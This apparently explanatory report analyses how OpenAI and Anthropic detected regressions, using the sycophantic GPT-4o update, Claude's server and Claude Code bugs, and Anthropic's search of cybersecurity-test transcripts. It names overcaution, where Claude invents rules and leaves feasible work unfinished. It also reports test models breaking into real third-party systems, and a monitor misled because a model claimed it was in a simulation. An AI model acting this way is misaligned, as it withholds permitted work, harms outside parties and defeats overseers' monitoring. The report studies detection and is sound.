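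If holding the update back would prevent the harm from a fault, a 25% chance of a fault justifies waiting whenever that harm is more than three times the harm from a needless delay. At 7%, it would have to be about fourteen times as large. Waiting seems right at 25% and perhaps at 7%, because this was a personality update to a product with 500 million weekly users, and a delay means that people keep the old version for another week or two.

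There is a good case against routinely letting testers' impressions decide whether an update launches. People who know the old model well may find any change of personality strange. If ten testers judge independently, any one of them can block a launch, and each wrongly objects to one sound update in twenty, they will block about 40% of sound updates. Managers would soon learn to overrule them. Vague objections are also hard to answer, and a few specialists may have different tastes from the product's users.

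The testers' warning in April also looks stronger in hindsight than it was. OpenAI has described one occasion when uneasy testers were right, but how useful their judgment is also depends on how often they were uneasy about updates that turned out fine. The company could measure this by having testers record their verdicts before each launch and comparing them with what happened afterward.

A reasonable compromise is to let an unexplained doubt delay a launch long enough for someone to investigate it. Here, the new reward signal based on approval was a good reason to look for flattery first. Testers could give the old and new models the same bad plans and count how many each endorses. If the old model endorsed 10% and the new one 30%, around 60 plans would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

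### What OpenAI promised to change

In May 2025 OpenAI announced these changes to its review:

- It would add sycophancy evaluations to the release process.
- Problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality could block a launch, even on the basis of qualitative evidence and despite good A/B results.
- Spot checks would count for more in the final decision.
- Some updates would go first to volunteers who wanted to give feedback.
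- It would improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests, and test more thoroughly whether models follow its published principles.
- It would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

The second change deals most directly with the April decision, but OpenAI gave no threshold at which a bad result would stop a launch. Georgetown Law noted in July 2025 that the company had published only general summaries of its fixes and had not arranged for anyone independent to verify them.

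### Measuring sycophancy in GPT-5

OpenAI published sycophancy scores three months later in its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). On a fixed set of messages that resembled real use, the most recent version of GPT-4o scored 0.145, where lower is better. GPT-5's fast model scored 0.052 and its reasoning model 0.040. In early A/B tests, the fast model was sycophantic 69% less often than GPT-4o with free users and 75% less often with paying users.

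The improvement is probably real, since sycophancy fell by similar proportions in the offline tests and in the sample of real replies. But OpenAI had used a sycophancy score as a reward in training. If the tests relied on the same grader, GPT-5 could have learned to avoid the kinds of flattery the grader recognizes while keeping subtler ones.

The withdrawn April update is the obvious model to check a sycophancy test against, because it is already known to be sycophantic. OpenAI's published results don't include it, so outsiders can't tell whether the new test would have caught the original failure.

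### Adding tests for emotional reliance and mental health

When OpenAI released GPT-5, it was still working on tests for emotional dependence and mental distress. It found them difficult to develop, partly because conversations involving either seemed to be rare. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (October 2025) introduced two tests, one for unhealthy emotional reliance on ChatGPT and one for conversations with users who show signs of delusions, psychosis or mania. Language models grade the replies, and the score is the share of replies that don't violate OpenAI's policies.

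OpenAI also ran the new tests on the August version of ChatGPT's default model, which it had launched without them. That version scored 0.507 for emotional reliance and 0.273 for mental health, while an updated model released on October 3 scored 0.976 and 0.926. The August version had scored 0.874 on an existing test of replies to users who expressed an intention to harm themselves, so a fairly good score on one test did not guarantee a good score on a closely related subject.

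OpenAI built the tests around difficult cases that its existing models handled poorly, so the low August scores don't mean that most real conversations went badly. Choosing such cases also makes a large improvement easier to achieve. Still, the scores give some support to legal filings, cited in *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), which claimed that GPT-5's system card revealed badly inadequate testing for such behavior.

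In November, OpenAI made both tests part of its standard review before a launch, according to its *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025). GPT-5.1 Instant scored 0.883 on the mental-health test, down from the October model's 0.944, and 0.945 on the emotional-reliance test, down from 0.986. The share of replies that violated policy therefore doubled on the first test and almost quadrupled on the second. OpenAI called the lower scores slight regressions and launched the model, noting that it still beat the August version.

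A/B tests suggested a slight improvement for mental health and a decline for emotional reliance, both with low statistical confidence. Such uncertainty is predictable when failures are rare. If one reply in a thousand were bad, detecting a 20% increase in bad replies would take about 400,000 replies from each model. So OpenAI continues to measure after launch, when it has more data.

The tests were also changing. The same August model scored 0.507 for emotional reliance in the October report and 0.688 in the November one. That difference is more than four times the decline OpenAI reported for GPT-5.1 Instant, so scores are comparable only within the same report.

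### Failures that appear only in long conversations

A user quoted by Georgetown Law reported that after an hour of conversation, GPT-4o was insisting that the user was a messenger from God. A test that stops after five replies will miss a model that starts to endorse a delusion only after twenty.

By November 2025, many of OpenAI's test conversations were very long, but everything before the final reply was fixed text. These tests could show how a model responded to a conversation that had already gone wrong, but not whether its own replies would have led the conversation there.

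OpenAI therefore introduced dynamic tests before it launched GPT-5.3 Instant in March 2026. Another model plays a difficult user and responds to the tested model, and the grader looks at every reply. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) explains that these tests can reveal problems that emerge only over long exchanges. In some areas, the fixed tests had also become too easy to distinguish between models.

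VentureBeat reported that GPT-5.3 Instant did worse than its predecessor on self-harm in both the fixed and the dynamic tests. Its score on the dynamic test was 0.911, down from 0.920. OpenAI saw no increase in bad replies during online trials, launched the model, and promised to investigate the difference between the test and trial results.

The table gives the share of replies that violated policy in OpenAI's dynamic tests of its reasoning models, calculated from the scores in the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026).

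| Model | Bad replies, self-harm | Bad replies, emotional reliance | Bad replies, mental health |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 9.6% | 14.3% | 24.7% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 4.5% | 4.7% | 2.5% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 2.3% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 1.9% | 1.9% |

GPT-5.5 gave fewer bad replies than GPT-5.1 Thinking on every test, but its rate of bad replies on the self-harm test was almost three times that of GPT-5.4 Thinking. At GPT-5.5's rate, 73% of conversations with twenty replies would contain at least one bad reply if bad replies occurred independently. They probably cluster, so fewer conversations would be affected, but more seriously. The tests are deliberately difficult simulations, so the rates in ordinary use should be far lower.

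The scores also don't show how much a model deteriorates during a conversation. They average over all replies, so a model that gives eighteen good replies and then two dangerous ones would score 0.90 for that conversation. OpenAI could show the problem by reporting the share of conversations with any violation, and separate scores for early and late replies.

### Results up to September 2026

In August 2026 OpenAI reported running its safety tests on updated GPT-5.6 models at their lowest reasoning settings, because most people use them that way. It also published its first separate evaluations for users under 18.

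OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra, the company's newest flagship, did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on all three dynamic tests and on emotional reliance in the tests for teenagers.

Outsiders still have to take most of this on trust. The programmer Simon Willison complained that the GPT-5.1 report gave almost no detail about what the tests cover. Sycophancy has also become less visible in OpenAI's reports. The GPT-5.5 system card has no section on it, although OpenAI may still test for it internally. The tests for emotional reliance and mental health only partly cover sycophancy, because a chatbot can praise a ruinous business plan to someone who is neither dependent on it nor unwell.

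## Claude's quality regressions of 2025 and 2026

Twice, users complained that Claude had become worse while Anthropic's tests still looked normal. Neither episode involved a change to the model itself, unlike OpenAI's April update. In August 2025 the faults were in the servers that run the models, and in March and April 2026 they were in Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers.

### Three server bugs in August 2025

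Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three overlapping bugs with separate causes. The longest-lasting one, which began on August 5, mistakenly sent about 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers that Anthropic was preparing for very long inputs, and those requests got worse answers. On August 29, engineers made a routine change to load balancing, the system that spreads requests across servers, and the misrouted share rose to 16% in the worst hour, on August 31.

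*Anthropic status* (Willison, 2025) quotes a notice in which Anthropic said the bug had affected "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests. That was true of requests, but about 30% of Claude Code users in this period had at least one message sent to the wrong servers. Some users were affected much more than others because later messages in a conversation usually went to the same server as earlier ones. Anthropic began deploying a fix on September 4.

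On August 25, engineers introduced another bug, a wrong setting on some servers that occasionally made Claude likely to produce words that should have been very unlikely. A reply in English might contain a Thai greeting, or code might contain an obvious syntax error. The bug affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until August 28 and Sonnet 4 until September 2. In its first public notice, Anthropic said the bug had affected Opus 4.1 for 56.5 hours.

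The remaining bug was in how the software chooses Claude's words. A language model gives every possible next token (a word or part of a word) a probability, and the software picks one of the most likely. In December 2024, engineers noticed that the software sometimes dropped the most likely token, because parts of the calculation rounded numbers differently and so ranked different tokens first. They added a workaround. In late August 2025, they corrected the rounding and removed the workaround, not knowing that it had also been hiding a fault in the compiler, the program that turns code into machine instructions. The fault now sometimes made a shortcut for finding the most likely tokens return completely wrong results, but only for certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests the chips process together).

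The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and even turning on debugging tools could change the result. The bug affected Haiku 3.5 and perhaps some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3. Anthropic reversed the change for Haiku on September 4 and for Opus 3 on September 12, after user reports that were consistent with the bug. Engineers could not reproduce it on Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there too. The December fault could have served as a known positive. Testing whether the most probable token was still available, across many batch sizes, might have caught the new fault before users did.

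### Why the usual tests missed the bugs

Anthropic relied on benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance metrics. Engineers also made spot checks and released changes to small "canary" groups first.

Anthropic says its evaluations missed the regressions partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. If a stray Chinese character breaks a line of code, Claude may see the error message, correct the line and still pass the test. A benchmark that counts only finished tasks would record a success, even though a user would have had to wait longer. Counting the errors along the way would make the benchmark more sensitive.

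The evaluations were also noisy, and Anthropic did not run them continuously on the production systems that serve users. This matters most for the routing bug, because test questions can't go to the wrong server if they bypass the system that distributes users' requests.

Engineers also had trouble investigating complaints. Anthropic's privacy rules limit when engineers may read conversations, especially those that users have not submitted as feedback. The rules are worth keeping, but they prevented engineers from seeing some of the replies they needed to reproduce the bugs.

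Complaints started in early August, and at first Anthropic could not distinguish them from the usual ones. It opened an investigation only in late August. When complaints jumped on August 29, nobody immediately connected the increase with that day's load-balancing change, which seemed too ordinary to matter. The reports also contradicted each other because users had different symptoms and many had none. On Amazon Bedrock, which also sells access to Claude, misrouting never affected more than 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests, so a customer who tested Claude there would almost certainly have found nothing.

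### How an average hides a fault

Suppose Claude normally passes 80% of the items in a test, and requests sent to the wrong server score 20 points lower. The 20-point drop is an assumption, since Anthropic has not published the real figure. With 0.8% of requests affected, the average falls by only 0.16 points. The table gives the number of items an auditor would need both before and after the change, using the earlier sample-size formula with a 5% false-alarm probability and 80% sensitivity.

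| Where the test runs | Share of items affected | Drop in the average | Items needed in each sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of the model that bypasses the routing system | 0% | None | No number is enough |
| Live system, from August 5 | 0.8% | 0.16 points | 1,000,000 |
| Live system, at the level of the worst hour | 16% | 3.2 points | 2,500 |
| The wrong servers only | 100% | 20 points | 80 |

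If the affected requests lost only 5 points instead of 20, the two figures for the live system would be sixteen times as high.

Testing more often would have helped only after August 29. Suppose Anthropic had a very large baseline and ran 1,000 items a day through the live system. With 16% of requests affected, each day's run would have about a 72% chance of flagging the drop, so a second run would probably catch it if the first did not. With 0.8% affected, the chance would be about 5%, no better than the false alarm rate. Misses at that level are random in principle, but no practical number of repeated runs would correct them.

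Splitting the results by server works much better. An auditor who compares groups of servers needs about 80 items per group, but a company with many models and several kinds of hardware may have many groups. With 200 groups and a 5% false-alarm probability for each, the audit would flag about ten healthy groups every round. Lowering that probability to 0.1% reduces false alarms to one every five rounds. It also raises the requirement to about 170 items per group, or 34,000 in total, which is still far fewer than a million.

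A targeted test can detect the stray characters with far fewer samples than a benchmark would need. Suppose one reply in a thousand contains Thai or Chinese text that nobody asked for. A program that searches for such text has a 95% chance of finding at least one case in about 3,000 replies, and it doesn't require reference answers. If the affected replies scored 20 points lower on a benchmark, detecting the drop in the average would take 64 million items in each sample.

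After the incident, Anthropic added tests for unexpected characters to its deployment process. These should work well if the bug that produced such characters returns, as long as they exclude translation requests. They would not have caught the routing bug, which produced worse answers in ordinary English.

### What Anthropic changed in September 2025

Anthropic announced three broader changes:

- It had developed evaluations that distinguish more reliably between working and broken implementations.
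- It would run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems.
- It would build tools for investigating user reports without giving up privacy.

Anthropic appears to have tested the new evaluations on known failures, which is the right way to develop them. It still had the broken versions and could rerun them. But it published no sensitivity figures, so outsiders don't know how large a fault must be for the evaluations to detect it.

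Anthropic expected the continuous evaluations to catch problems like the load-balancing error. Based on the figures above, they could have caught that error in the last days of August. In the first three weeks of the month, they would almost certainly have missed it unless Anthropic also split the results by server.

Outsiders can also test the live product. The MarginLab tracker runs programming tasks through Claude Code every day. In early 2026, Hacker News user qwesr123 pointed out in *Claude Code daily benchmarks for degradation tracking* that the tracker showed a statistically significant drop of about 4% over a month. If Claude usually solves about half the tasks, detecting a four-point drop takes roughly 2,500 tasks in each sample, or about 80 a day for a month. A tracker of that size can detect a change, but it takes weeks and gives little indication of the cause.

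### Three changes to Claude Code in spring 2026

Claude Code consists of one of Anthropic's models and a harness, the software that gives the model instructions, lets it edit files and manages its memory of the session. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 23, 2026) attributes the new complaints to three changes to the harness. People who used the models directly through Anthropic's programming interface (API) did not have these problems.

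On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort, which determines how long Claude thinks before acting, from high to medium because some users had been waiting so long that the program seemed frozen. Anthropic's tests had shown slightly worse results at medium effort for most tasks. The company judged the extra speed worth the decline, but underestimated how much users would mind. It added notices explaining how to change the setting, but most people kept the default, and Anthropic restored it to high on April 7.

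The March 26 change contained a bug. Claude's earlier reasoning normally stays in the session so that Claude can see why it made each edit. Anthropic meant to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Instead, the software deleted it at every turn for the rest of the session. Claude kept working with less and less record of its reasons, and users found it forgetful and repetitive.

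The bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software tests and Anthropic's own use of the product. An unrelated internal experiment made the bug harder to reproduce, and a change in how Claude Code displayed reasoning suppressed it in most command-line sessions, so even tests of the public version missed it. Engineers took over a week to find and confirm the cause, and fixed the bug on April 10.

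In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Willison (2026) counted 11 idle sessions on his computer and estimated that he spent more time in such sessions than in new ones, though Anthropic had called them a corner case. He may not be typical, but Anthropic could have measured how common idle sessions were before deciding how much to test them. Engineers could also run the tests without waiting an hour by setting the program's clock forward.

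The bug also made sessions use more compute, because the software could no longer reuse stored work from earlier turns. Anthropic thinks this explains why some users used up their allowance sooner than expected. An alert on the compute used per message in resumed sessions might have revealed the bug sooner than any test of Claude's answers.

On April 16, Anthropic released Opus 4.7 together with a new line in Claude Code's system prompt. The line set limits of 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final reply, unless the task required more detail. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no decline, but the line made Claude worse at programming, and Anthropic removed it on April 20.

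The last column of the table suggests a check that might have found each fault.

| Fault | Models | Duration | Possible check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | Sonnet 4 | 30 days | Scores for each group of servers |
| Corrupted output | Opus 4, Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4 | 2 to 8 days | Search for unexpected characters |
| Compiler fault | Haiku 3.5, perhaps Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | 9 to 18 days | Test that the likeliest token is available |
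| Lower reasoning effort | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | 34 days | Comparison of two groups of users |
| Deleted reasoning | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | 15 days | Tasks resumed after a simulated pause |
| Limits on reply length | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | 4 days | Wider tests with and without the new line |

### What users found before Anthropic did

Stella Laurenzo, who works at the chip company AMD, analyzed 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool uses from her team's work with Claude Code, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints*. She found that Claude had shifted from studying the code first toward editing it straight away. Her method could detect a change in how Claude worked even when it still finished the task, which Anthropic's benchmarks had been weak at detecting in 2025.

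Her results don't fully match Anthropic's explanation. Techzine's *Debate over Claude's performance heats up among Developers* reports that she saw shallower reasoning from the start of the year, two months before the lower effort setting took effect. Anthropic had also made Claude's reasoning less visible to users, which it says did not affect how the model worked. That change could have made the reasoning look shallower in users' records, or there may have been another cause that Anthropic has not identified.

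Anthropic also had some reason to doubt the complaints. People were sharing benchmark results as proof of a collapse, but the researcher Paul Calcraft pointed out that the results came from different sets of tasks. He found only small differences on the tasks that the sets had in common.

Still, the investigation was slow. Anthropic began looking into reports in early March, but at first neither its evaluations nor its staff's use reproduced the problems. Rajesh Jethwa, a technology executive quoted by LeadDev, noted that the public explanation came about seven weeks after the first change. Fortune (2026) reports that the company had earlier pointed users to its changelog, a running list of updates. A changelog can help users connect a problem with an intentional change, but it doesn't include bugs the developer hasn't found.

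People who run Claude Code automatically may notice a decline much later than those who watch it work. A Reddit user quoted by InfoQ said users don't notice such a decline until several tasks later. An auditor who relies on complaints may therefore hear mostly from people who use the tool interactively.

### Testing the faults again afterward

During the investigation, Anthropic removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and measured the effect of each removal (ablation), using a broader set of evaluations than it had run before the release. On one evaluation, the length limits caused a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

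A single bad result among many evaluations can occur by chance. With 20 evaluations and a 5% false-alarm probability for each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. But Anthropic found the drop in both models on the same evaluation, which would happen by chance only about 5% of the time if the models' results were independent. Removing the line was sensible even on this evidence, because Anthropic lost little by doing so.

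If Claude normally passes 80% of the tasks, detecting a three-point drop takes about 2,800 tasks per version. Testing a 50-line prompt by removing one line at a time would take about 140,000 runs for each model, and programming tasks are slow and expensive. If only one line does harm, engineers can find it in about six comparisons by removing half the lines, checking whether the score recovers, and repeating this on the half that contains the harmful line.

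A binary search for the harmful lines in a prompt could fail if the lines cause harm only in combination, and Anthropic says the length limits caused harm in combination with other prompt changes. Testing a new line alone against the old prompt could miss such an effect, much as OpenAI's separate tests did in April 2025. Developers should test each change both by itself and in the exact version they plan to release.

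Anthropic also ran its automated code reviewer on the code that had introduced the March 26 bug. The reviewer found the bug when it used Opus 4.7 and had access to all the relevant code, but not when it used Opus 4.6. Testing the reviewer on a known bug was a good check, and the result gave Anthropic a practical reason to let the reviewer see more of the code.

Finding this one bug is weak evidence that the reviewer would catch future bugs, however. One success in one attempt is statistically compatible with a sensitivity as low as 5%. Anthropic doesn't report how often the reviewer raises false alarms on sound code, and a reviewer that objects to everything would also have found the bug. A better trial would mix several dozen old bugs with a similar number of harmless changes and count both missed bugs and false alarms.

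### Gradual rollouts

In April 2026, Anthropic promised to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and to continue the ablations. It also promised that more of its staff would use exactly the version that customers get. Changes that might make Claude less capable would run for a soak period before wider release and reach users in stages.

A gradual rollout gives the auditor a comparison group. If a random 5% of users get a change on Monday, engineers can compare their complaints with everyone else's during the same week. A general rise in complaints would affect both groups, so only a difference between them points to the change. Anthropic had trouble connecting complaints with specific changes in August 2025 and again in spring 2026, a problem that random assignment largely solves.

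Random assignment also works when several changes overlap. If engineers assign each of three changes to users independently and at random, they can estimate the effect of each by comparing everyone who has it with everyone who doesn't. The changes of March and April were not assigned separately, and to Anthropic they looked like one broad, inconsistent decline.

Averages can still hide a fault during a rollout. Suppose users complain about 1% of sessions, 10% of sessions resume after an idle hour, and a bug doubles complaints in those resumed sessions. Detecting the overall rise from 1% to 1.1% would require about 163,000 sessions in each group, compared with about 2,300 if only resumed sessions were counted. A soak period also has to last long enough for the fault to appear. A half-hour soak period would have included no sessions that had been idle for an hour.

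Gradual rollouts delay improvements, and a company that needs to close a security hole can't wait two weeks to compare complaints. They also don't replace tests before release, because faults would still harm the users in the early stages. Anthropic used canary groups in 2025, but they did not reveal the server bugs, so the size of the group and what engineers measure in it matter more than having one.

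### Whether the first revision failed

In the Hacker News discussion *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the user data-ottawa asked why the "Quality evaluations in more places" that Anthropic had promised in September had not caught the prompt change or the caching bug.

Those evaluations most likely missed the 2026 faults because they covered a different layer. Anthropic had designed its September changes to catch faults in the servers and in the calculations that produce Claude's words. A test that sends questions directly to the model never passes through Claude Code's prompt or returns to an idle session, so it would have missed both faults however often it ran. The revision may have worked at the layer it was meant for. Anthropic says it could immediately confirm in 2026 that the API and the systems running the models were unaffected, although it published no data to support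 this.

Other parts of the revision should have carried over but apparently didn't. Anthropic had promised better tools for investigating user reports, yet it took until April to trace complaints that began in early March. It had also learned in 2025 that tests need to follow the same path as users' requests. In Claude Code, that path begins with the program on the user's computer, but seven months later Anthropic still had too few employees using the public version.

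The September revision seems to have been sound but too narrow. Anthropic corrected the kinds of fault it had just experienced and did not extend the lesson to the rest of the product. If it had listed every part of the product between the user's input and the model's answer, and required at least one test for each, it would have found that nobody was testing resumed sessions.

### Later episodes in 2026

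For two days in June 2026, Anthropic deliberately limited some of Claude's answers without telling users. According to Infobae's *Claude no sabotea el trabajo* (2026), Anthropic wanted to stop people from using its new model, Fable 5, to develop other AI models. It withdrew the hidden limits on June 10 and later called the secrecy a mistake. Users now see a notice when Claude blocks a request or passes it to another model.

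A Russian report, *Anthropic отрицает, что обучала Claude саботажу пользователей* (2026), gives Anthropic's estimate that the limits affected about 0.03% of traffic. If those answers were 20 points worse, detecting the drop in an overall average would take about 700 million items in each sample. A few hundred questions about building language models could have been enough to detect it, but an auditor would have needed to suspect a problem in that subject.

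Disclosed restrictions also complicate outside tests. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organizations could not fully evaluate the model because it refused some prompts and the weaker Opus 4.8 answered others. Their scores therefore describe the product customers get rather than Fable 5 alone. An auditor should record which model gave each answer and report results for both the product and the named model.

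In October 2026, Anthropic added two sentences to Claude Code's prompt telling Opus 5.5 not to recreate specific existing video games. This further prompt change gave some idea of how the company's April controls worked in practice. IBTimes Australia's *Claude Code Game Clone Ban Sparks Backlash* reports that developers noticed the instruction around October 27, and that Anthropic had neither announced it nor listed it in the changelog. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic confirms new Claude Code limits to prevent game cloning* reports that an employee confirmed the instruction on October 30 and asked people to send him any wrongful refusals.

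Anthropic has not said what tests it ran on those sentences or how often they cause refusals. A standard programming benchmark would probably miss the problem, since few of its tasks involve making games for clients. One developer, who makes digital versions of board games, reported that Claude kept working on his projects after the instruction appeared and refused only when he asked whether the rule applied to them. A tester who begins by asking about the rule may therefore get refusals that ordinary users would not. Some other refusals that users reported seem to come from Claude's cybersecurity safeguards instead.

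In late November, users complained that Claude was sabotaging long machine-learning projects. Edwin Arbus of Anthropic denied that the company had trained it to do so, and attributed some of the trouble to "overcaution". During a long task, Claude may make up rules for itself and keep following them after they stop being useful. Infobae reports that Anthropic had seen this in Opus 5.5 as well as Fable 5 and was working on a fix, with no date for it.

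This time Anthropic's own tests had measured a related problem. *Anthropic отрицает, что обучала Claude саботажу пользователей* cites the system card of Mythos 5.2, which has the same underlying model as Fable 5.2. On open-ended research tasks, Mythos 5.2 stopped without running an experiment in 63% of medium-level sessions. On programming tasks, it left feasible work unfinished in 6% to 13% of medium- and high-level sessions, compared with 4% for Fable 5.1. A few hundred sessions per model are enough to detect most differences this large, so a more sensitive test would have added little. But if Anthropic had set a limit on unfinished work before the tests began, it would have known whether to hold the model back.

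## Anthropic's search for unauthorized access in its test records

In July 2026 Anthropic searched the transcripts of its cybersecurity tests for cases in which Claude had broken into real computer systems. A transcript records a whole test run, including the model's written reasoning and every action it took. The tests take place before a model's release, so this was not an audit of a deployed system. But Anthropic has described its first search, an incident it missed, and the much larger search that followed, so outsiders can see what went wrong with the first one.

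### The July search

On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. This prompted Anthropic to search its own records for similar cases, as it describes in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic began the search on July 23, stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day, and had identified three incidents by July 24. It made them public on July 30.

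The search covered 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. All three incidents came from capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a practice machine and retrieve hidden data. An outside company, Irregular, built the exercises. Claude was told in its prompts that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave it access.

In four runs of one exercise, Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. In one run of another exercise, Mythos 5 published a harmful software package that 15 real systems installed. In the third exercise, an unreleased research model broke into an unrelated company's system, then stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

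The earliest of these runs took place in April, so the problem had gone undetected for about three months. Two of the three affected organizations had not noticed anything either, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third.

Anthropic's ordinary reviews had little chance of finding the incidents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company monitored some high-risk tests in real time but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterward. It doesn't give the sample size. Six of the 141,006 runs contained an incident, so a random 1% sample would have had a 6% chance of including at least one of them, and a 10% sample a 47% chance. A 95% chance would have required a sample of about 55,000 transcripts, or 39% of the total. Even a sample that large would have had a 61% chance of missing the Mythos 5 run. Failures this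 rare and serious justify having software read every transcript.

### What the July search left out

In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, which had agreed to look into the incidents independently, Anthropic found another set of runs with internet access that the July search had not covered. It scanned them and found a fourth incident, from January 2026.

According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), an early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable. It tried to abandon the task, but an error in the test software prevented this, and it then broke into a third party's machine. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* reports that Irregular also built this exercise.

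The January incident was already six months old at the time of the July search, so searching earlier or more often would not have helped. Anthropic attributes the gap to its use of an agentic search, in which an AI agent looks for relevant records. It chose this method because it had so many transcripts and wanted to disclose any incidents quickly. An agent that decides where to look can miss a whole batch, and nobody will notice unless they compare its work with a complete list of records.

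This was a fault of scope, because the search examined the wrong set of records. A search can also have a fault of recognition, where it covers the right transcript but misses the incident in it. Overall sensitivity is the share of incidents that lie in the searched records, multiplied by the share of those that the search detects. If a search covers 75% of incidents and detects 90% of those, it finds about 68% of all incidents. Perfect recognition would raise this only to 75%, while complete coverage would raise it to 90%.

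Anthropic's July search seems to have missed the fourth incident, from January, mainly because it left out some transcripts. Anthropic found the incident when it scanned those transcripts, and its later, wider search found no further incidents of similar severity in the records it had already covered. But Anthropic doesn't say whether it scanned the omitted transcripts in the same way as the others. If it used a better method in August, the July search might have missed the incident even if it had included the transcript.

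Anthropic discovered the gap largely by chance, because METR needed the transcripts for a different purpose. Anthropic could have found the gap in July by counting the runs of each test and checking that the search had covered them all.

### The wider search

After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, roughly 3,400 times as many as in July. They included all transcripts from its Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities, along with training environments, the logs of subagents (helpers that a model launches to do part of a task), and many tests unrelated to cybersecurity.

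An initial scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses and web addresses. It flagged 9.2 million transcripts, about 2% of the total, which Claude then reviewed more closely. The search found the four known incidents again, and Anthropic reports that it found no others of similar or greater severity.

Scanning for addresses before the closer review saves money. If it cost ten cents for Claude to review a transcript, reviewing all 481 million would cost $48 million, compared with $920,000 for the 9.2 million that the scan keeps. But Claude never reviews the transcripts that the scan discards, so it would miss any incidents in them.

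Searching for internet addresses was sensible because a model that attacks an outside system over the internet will nearly always leave an address in the transcript. The scan would probably be much worse at detecting a model that misused Anthropic's internal systems, since that need not involve a public address.

Reading a random sample of the discarded transcripts would do little to show that the scan had missed no incidents. If ten incidents remained among the 472 million discarded transcripts, someone would need to read about 122 million of them for a 95% chance of finding even one. Anthropic could learn more by running the scan on altered versions of the known incidents.

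Claude's review, by contrast, can flag too many transcripts. If it wrongly flagged one transcript in a thousand, people would have to read about 9,200 false alarms to find the seven runs that made up the four incidents. Anthropic doesn't report how many transcripts Claude flagged or how many of those a person read.

The wider search also probably left out tests that other organizations ran. On August 4, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions affecting real people and organizations. This happened in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI had deliberately given the model internet access. Anthropic treats this case separately from the four incidents and doesn't say whether the 481 million transcripts included AISI's runs.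 If they did, it is odd that Anthropic reported nothing else as serious from the search.

### What four out of four proves

The four incidents were known positives for the wider search, and it found all of them. If the search detects each incident independently with probability *s* (its sensitivity), it finds all four with probability *s*<sup>4</sup>, which is 5% when *s* is about 0.47. The result therefore shows only that the sensitivity is at least 47%, with one-sided 95% confidence. A search that misses half of all incidents would still find all four about one time in sixteen.

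Counting runs instead of incidents would raise the lower limit to 65%, provided the search found all seven runs. But four of those runs were attempts at the same exercise and ended in attacks on the same company, so they are closer to one trial than to four. To show a sensitivity of at least 90% with the same confidence, Anthropic would need a search that found 29 out of 29 independent incidents.

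Finding no new incidents is more reassuring than the lower limit alone suggests. With a sensitivity of 47%, the search would have had a 53% chance of missing one additional incident, but only about a 4% chance of missing all five if there were five. It is therefore unlikely to have missed many incidents, provided they resemble the known ones.

The four known incidents may not resemble any that remain undiscovered, because known incidents are often easier to find. The July search had already found three of the four, so an AI-based search could recognize those three. Anthropic also knew what all four looked like when it designed the wider search.

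Anthropic tested one of its monitors, which uses Opus 4.8 to review transcripts after the fact for sabotage and unusually reckless actions. The monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the incident with the software package, and Anthropic concludes that it would probably have missed the incident. Mythos 5 kept writing that it was in a simulation, which led the monitor to classify the actions as harmless. When Anthropic removed the written reasoning, the monitor flagged about half of the actions.

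Removing the reasoning from every transcript could cause other incidents to be missed. The same monitor caught the research model's incident only because that model had stated the harm. A reviewer should therefore see each transcript both with and without the reasoning. Anthropic doesn't say which version Claude saw in the wider search. Claude recognized both incidents in that search, so it was more sensitive to them than the monitor, but it might still miss an incident if the model gave a more convincing explanation.

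### Anthropic's change of explanation

In July Anthropic wrote that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, meaning that the main fault was in the test setup, not the models' behavior. For this judgment it relied heavily on the models' written reasoning, in which they usually described the systems they attacked as part of the exercise.

Anthropic withdrew this explanation in September. It wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed". By then it had run experiments to test whether the stated belief explained the actions.

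In one experiment, separate copies of Mythos 5 reviewed the outputs the model had received during the incident, one at a time and without the surrounding conversation. They judged that 79% probably came from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly recognized such evidence in only about 1% of its actions. The model could evidently recognize real systems when it was not in the middle of a task.

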